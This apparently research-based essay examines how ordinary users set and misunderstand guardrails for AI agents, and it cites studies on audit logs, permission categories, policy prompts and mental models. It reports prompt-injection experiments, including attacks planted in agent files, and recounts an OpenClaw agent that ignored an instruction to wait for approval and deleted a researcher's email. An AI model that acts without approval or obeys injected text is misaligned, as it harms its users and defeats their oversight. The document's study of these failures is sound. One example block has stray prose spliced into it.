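Showing Nora every action would give her more to review, and a person who has delegated a task to save time has good reason not to read a transcript of it. Even among the professionals Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 42.1% sometimes cut short or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee felt that following the reasoning closely would make them a maintainer of AI instead of someone who benefits from it.

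Yet 57.9% of respondents wanted persistent records or audit logs, and 45.8% wanted a clearer view of what the agent had accessed. These wishes are compatible with the complaint about reading, because Nora could search a log when something goes wrong without reading it every day. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products make important actions, unexpected behaviour and accessed resources easier to find, rather than just display more information.

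One way to do this is to summarise actions by their consequences. Instead of 40 tool calls, Nora might see "Sent three emails, one to a new address. Paid €180, which you can't undo here." Practitioners already sort requests roughly this way, and 76.6% of those surveyed check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may engage more with an overview than with a single command, although someone who rejects a plan may just want the work done differently. None of these figures shows that summaries help people catch harmful actions.

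Someone also has to decide what the summary leaves out. If a model writes the summary, hidden instructions can distort it, just as they can distort automatic review. Ordinary software could instead list payments and new recipients directly from the record of tool calls, but it would have more trouble recognising that an innocent-looking email gave away a friend's secret.

A preview would let Nora check a rule before saving it. The product could run the rule against last month's mail and show her the two messages out of 140 that it would have stopped. This would add nothing to her daily reading, and she would see if one of the two was to her doctor. But last month's mail probably contains no attack, so the preview would be better at revealing a rule that is too strict than one that misses attacks. Neither Michael and Roesner nor Salerno and colleagues tested such previews.

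Products offer some previews of an agent's plans. In manual mode, the older side panel of Claude's Chrome extension shows a plan listing the websites Claude intends to use, and Claude must ask before going beyond it. The newer panel, which Anthropic has introduced on some subscription plans and is extending to others, doesn't show a plan. It starts in automatic mode, and users who switch to manual mode approve actions one at a time, without seeing in advance which sites the task will involve.

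A history with an undo button would require less foresight. Nora could let the assistant reorganise her calendar, then check the result and reverse any mistakes. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission requests should state whether the user can reverse an action and how. One of their interviewees already uses backups and Git, which keeps earlier versions of files, to recover from an agent's mistakes. Anthropic lets organisations send detailed records of Cowork's tool calls, file access and approval decisions to their own monitoring software, where a security team can examine them. Nora has no security team, so she would need a much shorter history.

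Undo helps only if the user notices the mistake while she can still reverse it. She can restore a deleted appointment, for example, but she can't take back her address once the system has sent it to a stranger. For actions that can't be undone, she needs to see the request beforehand or rely on a limit she has already tested.

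## Putting a concern into words the system can enforce

Before Nora can test a limit, she has to state it in terms the software can apply. She thinks about consequences, such as losing money, sending a message to the wrong person or exposing a secret to a stranger. The software instead works with tools, their arguments (the details the model fills in for each call), file paths and scopes (bundles of access that a service grants to an app, such as "read and send mail"). Yan (2026) argues in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that users have to judge spending, publishing, deletion and access to private data across tools whose technical names don't describe those consequences.

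### One worry in two vocabularies

Suppose Nora asks the assistant to arrange a weekend at her sister's and worries that it will waste her money. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) discusses a similar request, "Handle my travel", which doesn't specify how much the agent may spend, which airports are acceptable, whether it may buy a non-refundable ticket, or who may see identity documents. The table translates Nora's worry into enforceable terms, using invented but typical tool names.

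| What Nora worries about | What the software can check |
|---|---|
| It will buy extras she didn't ask for | Which tools can spend: "book_ticket", "add_insurance", "start_trial" |
| It will spend too much | The "amount" argument, with a currency and a limit per payment or per trip |
| It will pay the wrong person | The "payee" argument, compared with a list of account numbers |
| She won't get the money back | A "refundable" argument, if the tool has one |
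| It will still be able to pay next month | The date when the payment scope expires |

A rule that covers only tools with "pay" or "buy" in their names would miss "start_trial", which costs nothing today but charges the user's card in 30 days. If the booking tool has no "refundable" argument, the user can't express a worry about refunds as a rule about arguments.

Someone else has to translate the user's concern into terms the system can enforce. A product can let her choose from plainly described categories of consequences, write a sentence describing her concern, or pick a preset level such as "strict".

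### Plain categories of consequence

Yan proposes letting users set rules for four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Nora could set deletion to "never" once, and the rule would apply to her email, her photos and any service she connects later. A model would identify which tools delete things.

To test this, Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to find and call tools. Three people independently labelled 120 of them, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes tools. They recorded what each tool does, whether it handles sensitive data, and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world. Their agreement was .88 for the first question and .89 for the other two, on scales where 1 is complete agreement, so people can apply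 these categories consistently.

Claude Sonnet 5 then labelled the tools from the names, descriptions and input formats their developers had written. Yan used 20 tools to refine the model's instructions and tested it on the other 100. The model's complete set of action labels matched the human labels for 69.0% of these 100 tools, and its main label matched for 90.0%. Across all 120 tools, including the 20 used for refinement, the model matched the complete set for 72.5%, compared with 43.3% for a search for action words and 16.7% for a method based on broad read, write and admin scopes.

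The 69.0% figure matters more to someone relying on a "never" rule. For example, a tool might move a file and email everyone who shares it. If the model labels the tool "modify" but misses "send", the main label is right, but Nora's "never send" rule won't stop the email. Some of the other mismatches are extra labels, which only cause unnecessary blocks.

Yan measured the effect by simulating a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the rest. When Yan's software sent uncertain labels to the user for review, the miss rate fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. Review missed wrong labels that had high confidence, and only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

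An assistant can get around a rule if the model misses just one tool the rule should cover. If Nora's assistant had five tools that could delete things, and the model had an independent 14% chance of missing each one, the chance that her rule would not cover at least one would be 1 − 0.86^5, or about 53%. That probably overstates the danger from everyday tools, since Yan chose difficult cases and collected more developer and database tools than many consumer products have. The danger could be greater if someone gave a tool a deliberately misleading description, which Yan didn't test.

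The model's labels can also change from one run to the next. Yan had it label ten difficult tools and ten clear ones, ten times each. The clear tools got the same labels every time, but five of the difficult ones got different action labels in different runs. Yan's software stores the labels when it first finds a tool, so a user keeps the labels from that first run.

Suppose a photo service has a tool called "clean up library", and the model labels it "delete" on Nora's laptop and "modify" on her phone. Both settings pages show "Delete something: never". She has no reason to check which tools the category covers, because it is supposed to save her from learning about them. If she tests the rule on her laptop, it will work, and she will wrongly conclude that her phone is safe too.

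Even stable labels may not match what a user understands by the category name. For a separate user experiment, Yan assigned the actions to categories in advance, without a live classifier. Reading bank transactions counted as accessing private information, but searching the inbox for trip confirmations belonged to no category and went ahead automatically. A user who chose "never" for private information could reasonably have expected the assistant to stay out of her inbox. "Spend money" covered both a $35 airport ride the user had asked for and a $25 lounge pass she hadn't, so neither "allow" nor "never" suited both purchases.

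Yan's classifier also labels each tool as a whole rather than each call, so it can't distinguish a harmless use of a general-purpose tool from a dangerous one. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

### What a written sentence leaves open

Nora could write her own rule instead, but some products accept only exact words or phrases. AWS's *AI guardrails in Amazon Quick* explains that an administrator can block up to 50 words or phrases of up to 36 characters each, and that the product blocks none by default. Blocking "home address" would not block the address itself.

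A model can work with a sentence such as "Do not share personal information", but the sentence doesn't settle cases like these:

| Open question | Example |
|---|---|
| Whose information does it cover? | A friend's new phone number |
| Does it matter if the recipient already has it? | Nora's address, in a letter to her landlord |
| Does a hint count? | "I'm away until the 12th", in a reply to a stranger |
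| Is it sharing if nobody receives a message? | Uploading her CV to a translation website |
| Does a later request override the rule? | "Fill in the hotel's passport form" |
| What should the assistant do when the rule applies? | Stop, ask her, or remove the details and send the rest |

Each of the first five questions has at least two possible answers, and the last has three, so Nora's five-word sentence has at least 2^5 × 3 = 96 readings.

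A product can have a model translate the user's sentence once, into rules that ordinary software enforces. Or it can give the sentence to a model before every action and let the model decide whether it applies.

### Translating the sentence into rules

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which a language model only fills in a small, fixed template, which ordinary software then turns into access rules. This prevents badly formed rules but not wrong ones. In the paper's example, a sentence lets someone see only a patient's medical identifier, but the correctly formed rule gives access to the whole record. The paper therefore checks each rule against its sentence rather than against a single reference answer, because there is often more than one correct way to write the same sentence as a rule.

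The translator also needs facts that aren't in the sentence. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) describes a system that turns help-desk requests into access policies. To handle a request about "the robot arm", it has to look up which service controls the arm. Nora's assistant would similarly have to find out who "my accountant" is. If it chose the wrong contact, it would produce a well-formed rule that let her bank statements go to the wrong person.

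Checks can catch some mistakes before the rules take effect. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes checking that every requirement in the text has at least one rule, and searching the rules for contradictions and unexpected permissions. A failed check may mean that the model mistranslated a requirement or that the requirement was ambiguous.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) says that a completely correct translation would require the text and the rules to give the same decision in every situation the system can reach. It notes that nobody can check this directly, because natural language is ambiguous. Nora's sentence has 96 readings, so it doesn't give a single decision for the rules to match.

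Having the assistant's own model write the rules adds another risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that someone who manipulates the model's instructions could get it to grant itself more access. A separate translator that sees only Nora's sentence would be harder to attack, but its rules might still not match what she meant.

### Reading the sentence before every action

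A model that interprets the sentence again for each email can take the context into account. It could let Nora's address be sent to the plumber but not to a stranger, without a separate rule for either. But because it interprets the sentence each time, it may make different decisions about two similar emails.

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) study this approach in online community moderation. They point out that what looks like a hard rule is only one more instruction to the model, ranked below the developer's own. They also worry that communities will stop discussing borderline cases, because moderators learn from those discussions where their rules need changing. Nora would have the same problem if the model decided her borderline cases without telling her.

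Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, tested the approach on phone permissions. They asked smartphone users to describe their privacy preferences in their own words and to decide whether apps should get access to data such as their location or contacts. This produced 307 statements and 14,682 decisions. The models agreed with the majority's choice in up to 86% of tasks, but agreement with some individuals was as low as 27%. Giving the model a user's own statement improved agreement for some people, in some cases to 100%, and reduced it for others. Whether it helped seemed to depend partly on how well the statement was written and whether it matched the user's actual decisions.

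When participants reconsidered cases where they had disagreed with the model, they preferred the model's choice 49% of the time. They also tended to grant more access than was safe, so a model that followed their preferences closely could make less safe decisions. The study assumed that apps wouldn't try to trick the model, which wouldn't hold for an assistant that reads email from strangers.

### Non-experts as writers of prompts and rules

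Early research on how well non-experts write prompts was discouraging. *An Empirical Categorization of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) cites a 2023 study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues as showing that non-experts, and people who approach prompting opportunistically, are largely inefficient at getting models to do their tasks. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), only two of 16 participants broke their task into steps and got the output they wanted.

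Models have since become much better at interpreting vague requests, and people have changed how they write prompts. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the requested action to letting the model infer it. Leaving the action unstated works in a conversation, where the user can correct a wrong guess, but it is a bad way to write a standing rule, which has to work on emails that haven't arrived yet.

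People leave things out even when they know exactly what to convey. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study in which paid participants had to reproduce complete instructions through a chat. They conveyed the whole instruction only 34% of the time.

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of ordinary users writing their own rules. In the study, 37 non-programmers labelled 100 YouTube comments on political topics according to whether they wanted to see them. Each participant then built a personal filter in three ways, by labelling more examples, writing keyword rules, and writing a prompt for a language model, with up to 15 minutes for each method.

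The prompts did best overall. They caught about 23 percentage points more of the unwanted comments than the keyword rules did, without removing significantly more wanted comments in proportion. But on average they reached 95% of their best overall score within five minutes and then improved little. Participants tended to add new kinds of unwanted comment rather than make their existing descriptions more precise, which they often found harder.

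Participants had particular trouble with matters of degree. One couldn't get the model to distinguish a minor insult, such as calling someone a fool, from a seriously harmful attack. Another wanted to remove "obvious disinformation", but the model applied the term differently. Keyword rules were easiest for a specific topic, such as news of a particular bombing. Labelling was easiest for people who recognised what bothered them but couldn't describe it. Nora might find it easier to mark ten emails she wouldn't want forwarded than to define "personal information".

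A current model would probably understand such prompts better, but mistakes do more harm when an assistant sends bank statements than when a filter misses an unpleasant comment.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well models fill in what a prompt omits. They tested 60 requirements that developers might want in tasks such as giving travel advice. When the prompt left out a requirement, the models still met it reliably in 41.1% of cases. For requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as a warning about the weather, this fell to 22.9%. Privacy rules are often conditional in this way, because they apply to some recipients and not others. Performance on unstated requirements was also about twice as likely to drop sharply when the model changed.

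Writing down every requirement didn't solve the problem, because performance could fall by 19% as the list grew. The study used models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so its exact rates are out of date. Yang and colleagues consider omissions less serious for end users, who usually write a prompt for one occasion. But when Nora writes a standing rule, she is in the same position as a developer.

Experts spend far longer on this kind of work. *PolicyPad* (2025) reports a 15-week study, in partnership with OpenAI, in which nine experts drafted policies for language models. They began by sorting example questions about mental health into categories.

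### Models that apply a customer's own policy

Some companies now offer models designed to follow a policy that the customer writes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that labels text according to any policy a developer gives it, without retraining. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* advises dividing the policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. Nora's sentence might become:

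```text
INSTRUCTION
Decide whether the assistant may send this message.
Answer ALLOW, ASK or BLOCK.

DEFINITIONS
Personal information: health, money, home address, travel dates,
and anything a friend has told Nora in confidence.
Known recipient: anyone in Nora's contacts.

A user worried about an AI system sharing private information can express that concern as three rules. The system blocks sending one-time login codes to anyone, asks before sending personal information unless the recipient is known, and allows everything else. If both the block and ask rules apply, the system blocks.

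EXAMPLES
"I'm away until the 12th", to a stranger: ASK
"The test came back fine", to Nora's doctor: ALLOW
"Your code is 482913", to Nora's sister: BLOCK
"See you on Friday", to a stranger: ALLOW
```

This policy is much clearer than "Do not share personal information", but it has a serious flaw. It lets the assistant tell Nora's landlord about her friend's divorce, because the landlord is in her contacts. The model also can't apply the policy unless the software identifies the recipient and indicates whether Nora knows them.

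OpenAI's guide recommends four to six short examples, including borderline cases. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and tells writers to state which rule takes priority and to send ambiguous cases to a person. A policy of about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) can work, but early tests suggest that 400 to 600 is best. Including several policies at once reduces accuracy slightly.

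The guide is for engineers, developers, programme managers and people who write policies for organisations, and even they find writing these policies difficult. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) calls converting moderation policies into prompts error-prone. Policy writers traditionally had people test their guidelines on invented and borderline cases, and a policy for a model needs testing too. OpenAI's guide says that one of developers' biggest challenges is defining policies that capture the risks to teenagers. The company therefore offered them ready-made policies in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). A product maker can hardly expect Nora to write better policies from scratch.

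A model could draft the policy for Nora. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the web and turns a short description into a full moderation policy. In several subject areas, its policies performed about as well as sections written by experts. The system could flag travel dates as sensitive, but its web searches couldn't show what Nora is willing to tell her landlord.

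### What "strict" and "cautious" hide

Preset levels require no writing and no knowledge of tools, but their labels leave out a lot, as Google Cloud's three safety levels for people who build agents show. "Relaxed" prioritizes flexible answers and speed, "balanced" prioritizes safe and natural conversation, and "strict" prioritizes deeper filtering. A strict agent must never produce content with "sensitive elements", but it's unclear from the description whether a question about a cancer diagnosis would lead to such content. Relaxed and balanced agents should never engage with harmful prompts, while strict ones should always "push back" against them, and it isn't clear which response is firmer.

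A level can also hide a trade-off between missing harmful messages and blocking harmless ones. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 messages, of which 10 are harmful. On "relaxed" it stops 6 harmful messages and 5 harmless ones. On "strict" it stops 9 harmful messages and 90 harmless ones. Switching from "relaxed" to "strict" would therefore stop 3 more harmful messages and 85 more harmless ones. Nora could judge whether that was worthwhile if the product gave her these figures, but not from the word "strict" alone.

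Nora also can't tell which dangers a level covers. An assistant set to "cautious" might ask more questions, refuse more requests or read fewer files. She may want tight limits on payments and loose ones on her calendar, but a single level applies to both. Google Cloud's levels filter what an agent reads and writes, so a builder who chose "strict" to prevent unwanted purchases would be using the wrong control. Google lets builders adjust or turn off individual safety guardrails, but then they have to understand what each one does.

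### Gains and losses

Nora's worry about wasting money on her trip would lead to a different setting under each approach:

| Approach | Possible setting | What she gains | What she loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence category | "Spend money: ask" | One enforced rule for every service | The rule treats a €3 bus ticket like a €300 flight, and may miss a mislabelled tool |
| Written sentence | "Only buy refundable tickets" | A rule about what she cares about | She can't be sure how a model will interpret it |
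| Preset level | "Cautious" | A choice that takes one click | She can't tell whether it limits spending at all |

A product could let users add a sentence to a category's rule, but only to make the rule stricter. If a model misinterpreted "Only buy refundable tickets", the rule "Spend money: ask" would still apply. Nora might miss a cheap fare, but the system couldn't buy anything without her approval. Yan's software already works similarly, applying the most restrictive rule that matches.

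This wouldn't help when Nora wants an exception that loosens a rule, such as letting the assistant send test results to her doctor without asking. For that, the product could show her a specific permission, with the doctor's name and email address, and ask her to confirm it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests such confirmations, though they add to the user's work. It also suggests templates with pre-approved limits for common tasks, which are less flexible but easier to check. A template for booking a trip could ask Nora questions she can answer without knowing any tool names, such as her maximum price, whether the ticket must be refundable, and who may see her passport.

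## How users think the system works

A template that asks Nora for her maximum price means she doesn't need to know the tool names, but she still has to predict what the assistant will do with her answer. She bases that prediction on her mental model, her working idea of how the system behaves. Suppose she sets "send email" to "ask". If she thinks of the assistant as a secretary, she expects to see everything before it goes out, so she has no reason to check whether the setting covers calendar invitations, which go out through a different tool. She would check if she thought of the setting as controlling only one tool.

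### Simplified models and misleading ones

A simplified mental model of the system is good enough for Nora if it lets her predict correctly what the system will do when a mistake would harm her, or if its errors only make her more careful than necessary. It misleads her when it causes her to rely on protection the system doesn't provide.

| Nora's idea | What she predicts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
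| "Blocked" takes the tool away | The assistant can't use that tool, whatever anyone writes to it | Correct if software enforces the block, though another tool may do the same job |
| It forgets things in long conversations | A rule she typed this morning may not hold this afternoon | Roughly correct, and otherwise it only makes her cautious |
| It obeys me because I'm its owner | A stranger's email can't give it orders | Wrong, because text in the email may change what it does |
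| Turning a permission off undoes what it allowed | A link the assistant shared yesterday stops working | Wrong if the setting covers only new actions |

The first two ideas are useful to her even though they leave out almost everything an engineer would mention. The last two sound just as sensible, but either could cause her to lose a bank statement.

Knowing how a system works doesn't always let users predict what it will do, either. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of people who configure AI companions, describes a user who knew that a schedule woke her agent and that it could then use tools. She had once mentioned her regret about a school she never attended, and after a scheduled wake-up the agent searched the school's website unprompted. Her understanding let her predict that the agent would wake up and do something, but not what it would do. It is safer for users to consider what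 an agent could do with its tools than to guess what it will choose to do.

### What users know and what they rarely know

Nora knows her own wishes, contacts and tolerance for risk better than anyone else does. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a separate study by Wu and colleagues, who asked 203 US adults to imagine training a personal assistant. For each combination of data and app, participants chose whether to share always, share but be asked next time, refuse but be asked next time, or never share. Their answers varied widely, and the same person might let one app use their location but refuse another. A product maker therefore can't work out Nora's answer from what most people choose.

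People sometimes notice a preference only when an agent violates it. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science undergraduates five everyday tasks to complete with OpenClaw. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used a comparable agent. Drafting and sending an email to a professor received the lowest trust rating of the five tasks (3.10 out of 5) and the highest rating for wanting the agent to ask first (4.65). Students regretted actions that the agent took without a preview, even when they rated the result as successful. The task included sending the email, so they had apparently assumed that the agent would show it to them first. The sample was small and only one task involved sending anything, so the ratings may reflect something particular to emailing a professor.

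Users know much less about where their data goes. An agent in a web browser may read a page's code as well as its visible text, and that code can contain personal information that never appears on the screen. Nora might see a delivery form while the agent also receives her account number. She couldn't find this out by looking more carefully at the page.

Attack routes are just as hard for users to guess. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes a flaw in earlier versions of OpenClaw that let an attacker take control after the user clicked a malicious link. A user who believed that strangers couldn't reach an agent on their own computer would not have expected this. Users also rarely know where the software enforces a limit, so they can't tell which other routes the limit leaves open.

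### Lessons from older security software

Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, asked 12 experienced email users to send a secret message with PGP 5.0, an encryption program with a graphical interface. Only a third signed and encrypted it correctly within 90 minutes. Three accidentally sent the secret without encryption. Seven encrypted messages to other people with their own public keys instead of the recipients' keys. The recipients couldn't have opened those messages, but the mistake makes sense for someone who imagines encryption as locking a box with their own key.

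In AI systems, the words "permission" and "memory" are also misleading metaphors, because they suggest more than the software provides. But PGP always treated the same key the same way, so someone who learned how keys worked could rely on that knowledge. An AI assistant may treat the same sentence differently at different times, and its maker can change what a setting does.

*Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (Wash, 2010) draws on interviews with 33 home computer users in the United States to describe eight models people have of viruses and hackers, four of each. Some people pictured hackers as burglars who might break into any computer. Others thought hackers went after "big fish", such as rich people or large companies, and so saw little reason to protect an ordinary PC. Neither model fits botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals use to attack other targets,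 because a computer can be useful to a botnet even if its owner has nothing worth stealing. The burglar model still gives people a reason to protect themselves.

The same reasoning applies to prompt injection. A fraudster can put a hidden instruction in a million emails without knowing who Nora is, so "nobody would bother with me" is a bad prediction. Wash's list of models doesn't fully cover this case because none of them includes a helpful program that might obey the attacker's instruction. His interviews also weren't designed to measure how common each model was.

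*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. Only 17% paid attention to permissions when they installed an app, and only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. The comprehension problem also applies to the screens where Nora connects her accounts, because those name technical kinds of access too. The attention figure is less useful today because Android then showed a list at installation that users had to accept in full, whereas an agent may ask about a single payment just before making it.

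People who write smart-home rules can also confuse events, which happen at a moment, with states, which last. "When it starts to rain, close the window" describes an event. If someone opens the window during a storm, the rule does nothing, because the rain has already started. "While it is raining, keep the window closed" describes a state and would close it again. Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, found that people interpreted such rules inconsistently. Brackenbury and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, showed 153 people online a series of rules, half of which had bugs. How well participants spotted a bug depended on the kind of bug and on whether the rules used events or states.

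Permissions for agents invite the same mistake:

1. On Monday, Nora's assistant shares a folder with a builder through a link.
2. On Tuesday, she sets "share files" to "never".
3. On Wednesday, the builder opens the folder.

Nora wanted a state in which no outsider can see her files, but her setting blocks only an event, the creation of a new link. She would have to cancel Monday's link separately. This lesson from smart homes applies fully here.

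### What people know about chatbots and agents

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey of ordinary chatbot users rather than enthusiasts. The survey screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024 and analysed the answers of 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. Of these, 53.8% didn't know that companies could use their data to improve a model, and another 10.5% believed that companies didn't do so. When asked whether they could opt out, 76.5% weren't sure and only 14.1% knew that they could, so users who haven't opted out may not know that the option exists.

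Of the 601 people who used chatbots at work, 142 had connected one to another program, such as a calendar or email. About half of those (72) had also given a chatbot material they hadn't created themselves. The share was similar for leisure use, where 63 of the 119 people who had connected a chatbot had also given one such material. Prompt injection requires both someone else's text and access to tools. But the survey doesn't show that these people misunderstood the danger, since work often requires handling other people's documents.

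Self-rated skill with technology or chatbots didn't predict who connected programs. At work, the only significant predictor was whether the employer allowed chatbots. The shares are probably out of date, because the survey took place before most people had access to agents.

In *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who had used agents that operate websites or other software through the screen. Many had no clear idea what data the agents collected or who received it. Some worried that agents could collect company files stored on their laptops, which the researchers describe as a mistake. Whether they were mistaken depends on the agent, since one confined to a browser may be unable to open those files, while one with access to the whole computer can. Users who assume all agents have the same access will overestimate what some can reach or underestimate what others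 can.

These interviewees were not typical users. All had a university degree, 14 were men, and some used agents they had developed themselves. Even so, one said of the documentation, "as a user, I'm never going to read it". Typical users seem unlikely to know more about data flows than they did, though they may have different misconceptions.

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) provides evidence closer to ordinary users. Its researchers watched 31 people think aloud while using two agents, and identified five barriers to using them. One was a mismatch between the user's mental model and the agent, which the researchers link to the agent hiding its plans and boundaries and working alone for long stretches. Another was premature trust, which they link to users handing over login details and letting the agent act in the real world. Premature trust matters for guardrails because someone who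 already trusts the agent has little reason to open its settings page.

OpenClaw's users have more to configure. The agent runs on their computers and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp. For *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), Akhond, Khatun and Uddin searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts and kept 162 that described security concerns. They added 180 reports from the project's page on GitHub, a site where developers share code and track faults, and found 521 instances of security weaknesses across the two sets. Problems with access made up 35.3%, exposure of sensitive data 18.4%, and injection 16.7%.

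One user connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram, then complained that it sent messages on Discord and Instagram "which I didn't give permission to". It's unclear from the post how the agent reached Instagram. The user may have connected Discord only to talk to the agent, while the software treated the connection as permission to send messages there.

The study counts the concerns people report but doesn't measure their understanding. People who write about OpenClaw's security may know more than other users, or may have had more trouble. Many commenters recommended limits that software can enforce. Of the 543 suggestions Akhond and colleagues collected, 27% were about restricting access and 17% were about isolating the agent from the rest of the computer.

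In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a model to label 73,093 first-person Reddit posts about OpenClaw, written between January and April 2026. Concerns centered on the conditions that users set around a task, such as what it cost, what the agent could reach and when it had to ask. In posts about how well the agent did a task, it met whatever the writer cared about 67.7% of the time. In posts about exposure to risk, it did so 10.7% of the time. People rarely post when nothing has gone wrong, so the second figure doesn't show how often limits fail. The posts are still evidence that many users care about limits and are unhappy with the ones they get.

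### An instruction is not a lock

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment and safety research at Meta, lost control of an OpenClaw agent that she had told to wait for her approval (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). The agent had waited when she tried it on a small "toy" inbox, but when she let it work on her real one, it began deleting her email. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

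Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, this had worked on the toy inbox for weeks. She said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction in the process.

Everything a model works with during a task, including the user's requests and the emails it reads, has to fit into a context window, a kind of working memory of limited size. When the window fills up, the agent performs compaction, replacing earlier material with a shorter summary that may leave out details. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens and an average email takes up 500. A toy inbox of 100 emails needs 50,000 tokens, which fits. A real inbox of 5,000 emails needs 2.5 million, more than twelve times what the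 window can hold. Yue could therefore learn little about the real inbox from her weeks of success with the toy one, because the test may never have filled the window.

This explanation is Yue's own. The agent's later message, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," seems to contradict it, but doesn't show that the agent still had the instruction while it was deleting, because Yue had just repeated the rule in her question. Accounts of the damage also differ. Ahmed quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the agent's message mentions hundreds of emails it had put in the trash or archived.

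The agent then promised to do better and wrote her instruction into MEMORY.md, its file of lasting notes, "as a hard rule". Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that such notes effectively survive compaction. The rule is therefore safer there than in a chat message, but the model may still fail to follow it, and the agent can edit the file. Withholding the tools for deleting and archiving would have enforced the limit. The agent could still have listed suggestions, which was all Yue had asked for at that stage.

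Her attempts to stop the agent illustrate the same misconception. She told it to stop twice, in different words, but it carried on. Readers later told her that OpenClaw has a built-in command triggered by a plain "stop". In a chat window, that command looks like an ordinary request because both are typed text, but software acts on the command, while the model has to interpret the request.

A commenter quoted by Akhond and colleagues recommends a similar precaution: "I ask it for confirmation before it makes any changes". This is sound advice if the commenter means a setting that software enforces. But the commenter may mean an instruction typed into the chat, which is the method Yue used without success.

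Instructions usually work, so people have good reason to trust them. But many users have also seen a chatbot break its rules. Over a quarter of people in the UK survey had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. Someone who has persuaded a chatbot to break its maker's rule has evidence that it might break a rule they typed themselves.

### A stranger's words

Nora's mail program shows who sent each message, so she may assume that the assistant separates her words from a stranger's just as reliably. Developers mark which text comes from the user and train models to give it priority. But the model processes everything as one sequence of text, and the priority is a learned tendency that can fail.

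*INFUSE* (2026) reports how 19 models behaved when researchers planted hostile instructions in the material they worked on. It combined 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios and recorded 41,824 attempts. A substantial fraction of the attacks changed what the agent did. More capable models weren't automatically more resistant, so Nora can't assume that the next upgrade will solve the problem. Models also rarely refused openly, so if she expects the assistant to warn her about suspicious instructions, she will wrongly take its silence as a sign that there were none.

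Adding protective instructions was the most effective single defence the researchers tested, though its effect on the agent's ordinary work varied between models. Such instructions are therefore worth writing, even though they don't stop every attack. The researchers planted all the attacks themselves, so the results don't show how often such attacks reach an ordinary inbox. Grosse and Ebert cite recent findings that actual exploits are rare.

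Text from a stranger's email can also remain in an agent's files after the email is gone. Zheng and colleagues describe experiments in which Tan and colleagues planted text in an agent's files over several steps. These attacks succeeded 95.5% of the time, even against models that strongly resisted simpler injections, because existing defences don't track where the text in important configuration files came from. An attacker's sentence could end up beside Nora's standing instructions, with nothing to show which she wrote.

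It is unclear how many people believe that an agent can always tell the difference. The UK survey covered behaviour rather than this belief, and the PrivWeb interviews focused on what happens to users' data. One PrivWeb participant imagined an attacker taking over the browser to get into the victim's email. The harm is realistic, but prompt injection needs only text that the agent will read, not a takeover. Some OpenClaw users describe the danger correctly, and one named malicious emails, web pages and documents as possible sources.

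A better simplified model for Nora would be "anyone whose text my assistant reads may be able to give it orders". This overstates the risk, since many attacks fail, but it leads her to ask who can send text to the assistant (for an inbox, anyone with her address) and what the assistant could do if it obeyed them.

### Can teaching close the gap?

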